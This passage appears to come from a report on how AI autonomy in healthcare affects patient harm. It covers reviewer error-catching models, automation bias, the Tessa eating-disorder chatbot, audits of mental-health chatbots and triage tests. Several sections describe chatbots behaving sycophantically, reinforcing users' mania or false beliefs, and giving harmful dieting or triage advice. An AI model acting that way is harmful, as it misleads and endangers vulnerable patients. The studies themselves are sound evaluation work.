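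The formula also treats d and p as separate, although reviewers may check less when errors are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error. A reviewer who knows the true error rate stops when more checking costs more than it saves. In this model, the share of drafts that go out with an undetected error is

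κ / (c − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the cost of an error that escapes, and R is the cost of repairing one that the reviewer finds. With Lijo's example values of 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the share is 0.85%.

This expression does not include the system's error rate. At 200 errors in 10,000 refills, such a reviewer catches 58% and lets about 85 through. If a better model makes only 100 errors, the reviewer spends less time checking and catches only 15%, so about 85 still get through and patients are no safer. Further improvements reduce that number only once the system's error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worth the time. A wrong prescription may take far more than ten hours to put right, which would lower the threshold but leave the pattern the same.

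Overconfidence makes this worse. A reviewer who believes the error rate is 0.2% when it is 2% would not check at all. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written briefs about company filings. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. This is only weak evidence of how people behave.

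Some evidence suggests that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. About 1% of the scans in that work then showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of the radiologists read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Rarity is a separate problem from tiredness. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, readers who chose their own pace and breaks did not become less accurate the longer they worked.

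Finally, the formula counts each error once, but an error in the record can cause more errors later. The next renewal may copy a wrong dose, and so may a hospital that admits the patient. The VA's April 2023 software patch fixed only new prescriptions. According to VA OIG, data on about 120,000 patients stayed wrong, and a pharmacy council accepted that the errors would disappear as the prescriptions expired over the following year. About 67,000 of those patients had received prescriptions at hospitals on the old software, and the VA did not know whether any of them had come to harm. In February 2025, VA OIG closed its recommendation to correct the data, and in May 2025 it closed its recommendation on reviewing the affected patients.

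### When more autonomy does not mean more harm

If autonomy lowers d and changes nothing else, harm rises, but removing a reviewer can also remove harm that the reviewer causes. The formula has no term for a reviewer who rejects a correct renewal or changes a correct dose. In the refill example, review catches 120 errors, so reviewers who spoiled more than about 1.2% of the 9,800 correct refills would add more errors than they removed. For an agent with an error rate of 0.2%, the limit would be about 0.12%. So as a system improves, its reviewers have to introduce fewer errors, or review does net harm.

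Experiments suggest that this is a real possibility. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to make results worse. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the AI's suggestion. In the 104 cases where they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 33, although the AI may have been wrong in some of the others too. In a setting closer to clinical sign-off, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) found that physicians' oversight did not reliably improve the quality of an AI's diagnoses. These studies don't show that reviewers of prescriptions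 add more errors than they catch, but a hospital should measure both.

Waiting for approval can also hurt patients. Suppose review delays 500 of the 10,000 refills until after the patient has run out of tablets. Review prevents 60 harmful errors, so it does more harm than good if the average gap in treatment is more than 12% as bad as one of those errors. That could easily be the case for a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, but not for one that a patient can safely miss for two days.

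Another fault at the VA shows how delay can harm patients. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (VA OIG, 2022) describes more than 11,000 orders that the new software failed to deliver between October 2020 and June 2021, without alerting the clinicians who had placed them. A department official disputed whether the many imaging orders among them had gone unfilled. The VA's reviewers identified 149 adverse events and rated 2 as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the minor cases, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment. These orders were lost rather than waiting for a signature, but an order sitting in a queue doesn't help the patient in either case.

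Part of the appeal of the split that Jia and colleagues propose is that giving a system more autonomy on easy cases could free reviewers for hard ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark and randomized study of physicians working with AI, argues that continuous case-by-case oversight does not scale and is too mentally demanding to sustain as the volume of AI recommendations grows. Suppose 8,000 of the refills are easy and contain 40 errors, while the other 2,000 contain 160. The agent sends the easy ones without review, and the clinicians review only the hard ones. If the extra time lets them catch 80% of the errors there, 32 get through. With the 40 from the easy group, 72 errors take effect, compared with 80 when clinicians reviewed everything. The split is better only if the reviewers catch more than 75% of the errors in the hard group and the agent sorts the patients correctly.

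Total harm also depends on how much a system is used. A hypothetical health chatbot has 5 million conversations and gives harmful advice in 1% of them. Nobody reviews its replies, but patients ignore or correct 90% of the bad advice in time, and the average remaining error is a tenth as severe as a bad refill. The total harm is equivalent to 500 bad refills, five times that of the unreviewed refill agent, though the chatbot's expected harm per use is 100 times lower. A regulator may care more about the total, and a patient about the risk per use. Liu and Liu's scale puts the chatbot at A0 and the agent at A3, so ranking them by level would wrongly suggest that the agent does more total harm. Since no clinician approves either system's output, the chatbot's larger total comes from its number of users, not from greater autonomy.

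### Harm compared with the care patients would otherwise get

A figure of 100 harmful errors means little until we know what would have happened without the agent. If the clinic's staff would have left 150 harmful errors while renewing the same prescriptions by hand, both versions of the agent are an improvement. If they would have left 60, the reviewed agent is better than the staff and the unreviewed one is worse. We should therefore compare the harm with the agent to the harm from the care the same patients would otherwise get, including care that comes late or not at all.

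Existing care has errors too. *Impact of Electronic Health Record Interface Design on Unsafe Prescribing* found that 12.27% of 2.6 million prescriptions for three drugs in England in 2018 breached national safety guidance. *The Challenges of Electronic Health Records and Diabetes Electronic Prescribing* reports error rates of 5% to 38% for electronic prescriptions, but only 2.7% of prescriptions had the potential for a severe adverse drug event. These figures don't show that an agent with a 2% error rate would be safer than a doctor, because breaching guidance, making any error and risking severe harm are different things. A fair comparison has to count the same kind of error in similar patients.

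*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) made that kind of comparison for a tool that advises clinicians. Physicians who rated the visits found a treatment error rate 12.7% lower, in relative terms, with the tool than without it. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained any error, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the same physicians rated both groups, the difference between the groups' error rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

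The right comparison also depends on the patient. Without the agent, someone who cannot get an appointment before the tablets run out may go a week without treatment, while the dizzy patient on lisinopril may have a nurse read the message and ask for a blood-pressure reading. An agent that immediately renews both prescriptions helps the first patient and endangers the second, even if it lowers the total harm.

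## Systems that only talk: scripted chatbots and language-model assistants

Rule-based chatbots and language-model assistants have the same action scope, because all they can do is talk. If no clinician reads the replies before the patient does, they also have the same autonomy. Any difference in harm must then come from other factors, mainly how each system produces its replies and what patients do with them. Developers can look for most of a script's failures before launch. A language model can handle far more of what patients type, but its failures are harder to list.

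### How a scripted chatbot chooses a reply

A scripted chatbot usually starts by matching the patient's message to an intent, a category such as "refill request" or "side effect" that its developers have prepared for. The simplest programs look for keywords. Others score how well the message matches example phrases for each intent and choose the intent with the highest score. If no score is high enough, the program sends a stock reply, such as a request to rephrase. Once it has an intent, the program follows a decision tree of prewritten questions, using each answer to choose the next question. Every path ends in prewritten advice.

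This can go wrong for the dizzy patient on lisinopril at several points. "Everything goes black when I get out of bed" may contain none of the keywords for dizziness, so the program doesn't recognize the symptom and asks the patient to rephrase. If it does recognize the symptom, it may ask "Are you dizzy now?" The patient, who is sitting down, answers no and is sent to the branch for symptoms that have passed. Even the advice on the right branch may lack a warning, such as one to get help after a fall, because nobody thought to write it.

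Unrecognized messages are a particular problem in mental health, where people often hint at danger instead of stating it. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbot tools that rely on fixed rules or overlook indirect signs of risk, such as "I feel very sad and hopeless".

Authors can find many of these faults before launch because the number of replies is finite. A tree with six yes-or-no questions has at most 64 paths, and a nurse could read the advice at the end of each in an afternoon, looking for missing warnings and badly drawn branches. Patients can phrase their messages in endless ways, so testers can only try a sample. But the same words at the same point in the tree always get the same reply, so once someone reports a mistake, the authors can reproduce it and correct it without changing the other replies. A scripted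 chatbot can only send sentences that someone wrote, though a harmless sentence can still do damage as the answer to the wrong message.

### Tessa, a scripted chatbot that began to generate answers

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered to the public to help prevent eating disorders. Its developers, who included psychologists at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote a program of guided conversations about body image, and the company Cass ran it on its chatbot platform. In a randomized trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used the chatbot had modestly lower concerns about weight and shape after three and six months than those on a waiting list.

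*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), by Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, reviews up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users of a scripted chatbot. The most common problem, as is usual for scripted programs, was that the chatbot could not respond properly when users said something its developers had not expected. The team wrote new replies as it found these gaps.

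In late May 2023, shortly before NEDA was due to close its human-staffed helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. This is ordinary advice for many dieters, but it can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline almost immediately.

NPR reported in June 2023 that the developers had built Tessa as a rule-based program that could not stray from its script. Cass's chief executive said the company had added a generative-AI question-and-answer feature in an upgrade the year before. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change. So the body-image program was scripted, and the dieting advice very probably came from the generated answers, although outsiders cannot confirm this for each message without Cass's logs.

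The upgrade did not change Tessa's autonomy or action scope. Tessa still only talked, and no clinician read its replies before users saw them. But the trial had tested the scripted program, and the developers had reviewed the scripted replies, so NEDA could learn little from either about how the new feature would behave.

### How generated replies go wrong

A language model builds its reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the conversation so far. A likely continuation can be false, and the model writes invented facts in the same assured tone as real ones. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes a test by ECRI, a US patient-safety organization, in which a chatbot approved placing an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. This electrode is a pad that carries current back out of the body during some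 operations, and placing it there could burn the patient.

Language models may leave out important information more often than they make things up. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, cite an evaluation of AI-written clinical summaries that found invented content in 1.47% and clinically significant omissions in 3.45%. They point out that summarizing a record is easier than answering a patient's open questions, so these rates may not carry over. Omissions are also harder for patients to spot, because a reply that leaves out "call an ambulance if you faint" reads just as smoothly as one that includes it.

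Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. A patient who writes "I think it's just the heat, isn't it?" invites agreement. This can compound over a long conversation, because the model's earlier replies become part of the text it continues. If its second reply accepted the heat as the cause, an eighth reply about blood pressure would have to contradict it. Developers have rarely checked for this kind of drift. None of the eight cancer chatbot studies that Jeong and colleagues reviewed tested whether the chatbot retained context throughout a conversation.

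A language model may also reply differently when it gets the same message again. Testing one therefore gives a failure rate for the messages the testers tried, whereas testing a script can produce a list of faults to correct.

### Nine chatbots in simulated mental-health conversations

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, examined whole conversations instead of single replies. One language model played a troubled user, a second was the chatbot under test, and a third scored the chatbot's replies for risk. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or an insecure attachment to other people. Each also wanted one of six things from the chatbot, such as confirmation of a false belief, help with a risky plan, or a companion to depend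 on. Each of the resulting 30 user profiles had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

The nine models were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B. The main score measured "concerning behavior" from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues sorted the conversations into four patterns: the risk stayed low, rose gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell. Intervening at early points of escalation reduced the risk.

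The worst scores came when a chatbot's support reinforced the user's illness. In an invented example, a user in a manic episode has slept three hours and plans to put their savings into a new business. The chatbot praises their energy, helps with the business plan, and drafts a letter of resignation. Each reply would suit a rested person with a sound idea, so a reviewer who read the replies one at a time could easily miss the problem. The control conversations support this explanation of the scores, since the chatbots scored much better when the simulated user was a healthy adult with the same kinds of request.

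Newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Because Claude models also played the users and did the scoring, the researchers repeated the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9, still below every other chatbot's original score. The researchers did not repeat the audit for the other eight chatbots, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps between scores.

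The automatic scoring seems about as reliable as one clinician's opinion, which is not very reliable. The automatic scores correlated at 0.49 with the ratings of 27 clinicians, while the ratings of two clinicians who judged the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The clinicians found the conversations realistic, rating only 1% of the exchanges as clearly artificial. But the simulated users were told to draw out a safety failure, so the scores are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

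Even a low failure rate could affect many people. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users express a suicidal plan or intent each week. If the chatbot mishandled one in a thousand of them, that would be 1,200 people a week. In the scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues tested, a good reply recognizes a hint of suicidal thoughts, asks at least one direct question about them and gives specific sources of help. A dangerous reply ignores the hint, plays it down, or encourages the user to rely on the chatbot instead of on people. Three clinicians applied the guide to the same 90 simulated conversations and agreed fairly well, with a chance-corrected score of 0.77. So a safe reply can be defined, even though developers cannot write every reply in advance.

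### Tests of how chatbots judge urgency

Many people consult a chatbot to decide whether they need a doctor. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a poll by the health research organization KFF found that 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot that advises a user on whether to seek care is doing triage, which means judging how soon a patient needs care and where. It can recommend care that is less urgent than the patient needs (undertriage) or more urgent (overtriage).

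OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it from January 9 to 11, when it ran on the model GPT-5 mini. They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They submitted each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines.

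The system did well in the middle of this range and badly at both ends. It was right in 93% of responses to cases that could wait for weeks. But it undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also overtriaged problems that patients could watch at home in 83 of 128 responses. It sent none of these patients to the emergency department, so most of them would have made an unnecessary appointment.

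The headline figure of 52% comes from just two illnesses: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health never undertriaged in a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. It seems to recognize emergencies with well-known symptoms more readily than those identified by how fast the patient is getting worse. In one asthma case, it noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but dismissed this because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

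Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the exam format produced much of this result. They gave the same cases, without the 16 variations, to six general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received each case twice in the original multiple-choice format, then twice as a message written in a patient's style, which it could answer freely. Two language models sorted the free answers into the four categories, and the ranges in the table show where they disagreed.

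| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, multiple choice: undertriaged | Six models, multiple choice: undertriaged | Six models, free answers: undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
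| All | 52% | 17% | 50% |

When the six models had to answer the patient-style messages with a single letter, undertriage dropped from 50% to 21%. Multiple choice had the opposite effect in a separate asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department in none of 25 runs, compared with all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

Free answers are hard to score because they are often conditional. A typical reply to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The scoring models classified such advice as "24 to 48 hours". Of all the free answers, 60% depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. A real patient could write back with the reading, but a test that stops after one message leaves out that exchange.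 Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

So it would be wrong to say that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. The asthma result is harder to dismiss, because all the systems undertriaged the symptoms-only case in most runs, whatever the format. Whether this is a dangerous error is disputed. A physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the patient needed the emergency department, while the three physicians behind the original test agreed closely on their ratings. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief, so if a chatbot errs on such a case, it should probably err toward sending the patient to the emergency department.

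Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a mild form of sycophancy. Some versions of the cases included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", or a false alarm. When two neighboring answers were acceptable, such remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the new recommendations were still acceptable.

More troublingly, ChatGPT Health inconsistently showed its prewritten banner linking to a suicide and crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Of 14 versions of seven cases about suicidal thoughts, only 4 triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. The banner's wording is as safe as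 any other scripted text, but the banner helps only if the system recognizes when to show it. Scripted chatbots have the same problem when matching a message to an intent.

Tests of psychiatric emergencies were more reassuring. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 written cases at four levels of urgency. The models undertriaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%, with a wide plausible range of about 2% to 16%), but in each of these they still recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Their reasoning in the missed cases often acknowledged a severe decline but gave weight to the absence of suicidal intent or violence. The models rated their confidence as high in all 23.

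Of all the wrong answers, 97% were too urgent. For patients who needed an assessment within a week, the models were right only 20% of the time. Too much caution is safer than too little for one patient, but it becomes a problem if millions of people ask and clinics have to see those who could have waited. The test was also easier than real use because each message contained every fact the model needed, typically in more than 500 words, and few people in a crisis write such complete messages.

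### What happens when ordinary people use the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, led by the University of Oxford, of how well members of the public judge symptoms with a language model's help. The trial recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each received up to two of ten written scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service.

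When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The models mentioned one in about 69% of their conversations with participants, and the participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. So correct information was lost in both directions, from the participants to the models and from the models to the participants.

The transcripts help explain both losses. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and in only 7 of those 16 did the participant add more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking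 out the right ones. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. When two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming relevant conditions compared with people using the models. Compared with the care people would otherwise seek, the assistants did not make decisions about urgency measurably worse, but they did not improve them either.

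The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or panic. The models are also more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to know more but leave open whether people will get more out of them. The result also calls for caution about simulated users, because a language model playing the patient did better than the human participants, and its scores hardly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

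### How advice turns into harm

An assistant can't give a patient a new drug, but its bad advice can still harm patients who follow it. They can stop taking their tablets, double the dose, or wait until Monday to get help for an asthma attack. Liu and Liu, in their article on consumer health models, cite case reports in which chatbots encouraged users to taper psychiatric drugs abruptly, which can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. When a patient stops a drug, the first sign may be an overdue refill.

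The patient accounts for nearly all of d, the share of errors in the earlier calculation that someone catches before they take effect. But patients can also disregard good advice. In the Oxford-led trial, some participants steered a model away from its mistakes, while others received the right answer and left it out of their own. The severity of an error depends on the question. Wrong advice about a sore throat mostly wastes time, while wrong advice about ketoacidosis can be fatal, even though the assistant has the same autonomy and action scope in both conversations.

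ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. Artificial intelligence in general had led the previous year's list (*Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*). ECRI's concern includes chatbot use by clinicians and hospital staff. In its tests, chatbots recommended products, or ways of using them, that could harm patients or staff (*Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026*). A surgical team that followed a chatbot's mistaken advice about an electrode would have carried out the error itself.

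ECRI's ranking draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and product tests, but it is an expert judgment about priorities, not a count of injuries. It also covers only general chatbots. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately left out products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health. ECRI advises users to check a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source. That is sensible advice for a nurse with colleagues nearby, but it is much harder to follow for the patients ECRI worries about most, who turn to a chatbot because care has become too expensive or the local clinic has closed.

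### Evidence of benefit, and whether newer models are safer

An assistant that asks the right questions may avoid some of the losses in the Oxford-led trial. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. The study randomly assigned them to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini models. In one version the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. The other four kept asking for more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses. These four were on average about 28% more accurate, meaning that their first five suggestions more often included the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a clinician.

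Two of the four interviewing versions used the standard questions that medical students learn, and the other two chose their own. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with freely chosen ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The partly scripted interviews therefore did at least as well here as the improvised ones. In the partly scripted interviews, the model still interpreted the patient's wording and drew the conclusion.

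Breda and colleagues also had clinicians read 517 of the conversations and write their own lists of possible diagnoses. The assistant's lists had 2.56 times the odds of containing the right diagnosis compared with the clinicians' lists, and its advantage was greatest when the clinicians felt unsure. The comparison favors the assistant somewhat, because the clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. The right diagnosis was whatever users said a clinician had told them, and only 1,228 users reported one. The results therefore leave out people who never saw a clinician, perhaps because the assistant or their own judgment had reassured them. A correct list of diagnoses also doesn't show that users then sought care at the right time. Even so, the evidence comes from people with real symptoms, and the accuracy is far above the 20% to 40% that Breda and colleagues cite for older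 symptom checkers.

Newer models have improved unevenly. In the audit of mental-health conversations, they were clearly safer, apart from Grok. In the test of psychiatric triage, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. The share of emergencies recognized rose by 7.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4.2 for Grok, stayed the same for GPT-5, and fell by 3.6 for Gemini Pro. With only 28 emergency cases per model, these changes amount to one or two cases each. Gemini Pro's overall accuracy rose by 25 points, so a model can get much better at triage overall without recognizing more emergencies. The newest models in any of these tests date from early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

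Another way to make assistants safer is to reintroduce some scripting. Vowels and colleagues built a system in which one model talks with the user, a second monitors the conversation for signs of danger, and a third works through a fixed set of questions about risk once the second flags a danger. In simulated conversations, the system usually completed the whole assessment. Clinicians can check the fixed questions in advance, as with any script. But the questions reach the user only if the second model detects the danger, and in an earlier study, the therapy chatbot that the system builds on detected only a minority of the risks that a human reader did.

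## Clinician sign-off as a check on drafts and proposed orders

When a chatbot advises a patient, usually only the patient can catch a mistake. With sign-off, the system drafts a message, a visit note or an order, and the draft takes effect only when a clinician approves it, with or without changes. In the earlier calculation, d is the share of harmful errors that someone catches in time, and this clinician catches most of those. In experiments, d is well below 1 and depends heavily on what the reviewer knows and can see.

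### What a reviewer needs in order to catch an error

Suppose the refill agent proposes to renew the dizzy patient's lisinopril, and a doctor reviews the proposal. The draft doesn't mention the dizziness, and the omission is hard to notice because everything in the draft is true. The dose and the normal blood-pressure reading from four months ago both match the record. Doctors can miss such omissions as easily as patients do, and *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* warns that they are harder to detect than invented information.

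The doctor also needs something to check the draft against. If the screen shows the patient's message beside the order, a doctor who reads both will probably see the problem. If it shows only the drug, the dose and the last reading, even a careful doctor might approve the order. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

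Checking 10,000 refills at one minute each also takes 167 hours. *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Some drafts create work without saving any. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the replies the AI drafted for them. The AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never got a response.

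Refusing a draft also has to be easy. If approval takes one click and refusal means opening the chart, writing a new order and explaining why, a busy doctor has a reason to let a doubtful draft through. The review screen in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* avoided this by placing the option to send the drafted message to the patient beside the option to arrange a follow-up consultation. It also showed the full conversation with the patient next to the draft note.

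### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers measured it in medicine long before language models arrived. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites an older meta-analysis, which found that faulty decision-support software made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. *Black Box Warning* describes two studies that are closer to the refill case. In one, wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors. In the other, clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

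Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment with 27 radiologists, which *Augmentation or erosion* describes in detail. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. The researchers chose the errors, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to practice.

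For language models, some of the clearest evidence comes from a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It gave 44 physicians ChatGPT's recommendations on written cases, which they could choose to consult. The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, while the group given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the effect of the errors, not of using AI. It appeared even though all the physicians had been trained to work with such models.

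These trials tested advice, whereas in sign-off the clinician reviews a finished draft. In the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages mentioned earlier, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. A dermatology study gives a similar figure, though it was not designed to test sign-off.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, 736 decisions in total. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. CORA is a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts can be used to compare how the physicians responded when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

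| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's first answer right | 467 of 473 stayed right | 31 of 48 stayed right |
| Physician's first answer wrong | 110 of 171 became right | 0 of 44 became right |

CORA helped the physicians, but accepting all its answers, 87.5% of which were right, would have helped them more. As reviewers of CORA's answers, the physicians stopped 31 of its 92 errors (34%) but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where it was right, so their review raised the number of errors from 92 to 128. Reviewers in real practice might do better, because they can order a test or ask the patient a question instead of choosing from a list, or worse, because few doctors work out their own answer before they open a draft.

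Physicians trusted CORA more when its citations seemed to support its answer, whether or not the answer was right. When a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have found a source convincing because they already accepted CORA's answer. Links to sources are often suggested as a way to make AI drafts easier to check, but here physicians were less likely to reject a wrong answer when a cited source seemed to support it.

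The Google study with the two-option review screen was closer to actual clinical practice. A system called g-AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a note with a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. Experienced primary care physicians edited the drafts and decided whether to send the message, which they did in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians rated the original and edited drafts. The edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios as well, including the 21.7% of scenarios in which they made it worse. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was already right in 81.7% of scenarios, which often left little to improve, but this does less to explain why some diagnoses got worse. Review took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

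### Drafts in everyday use

Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. During a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used one for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3% they found an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or an instruction to start aspirin that the physician had never given. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error. The true number could be higher, because the physicians rated drafts of their own visits and could not report errors they missed.

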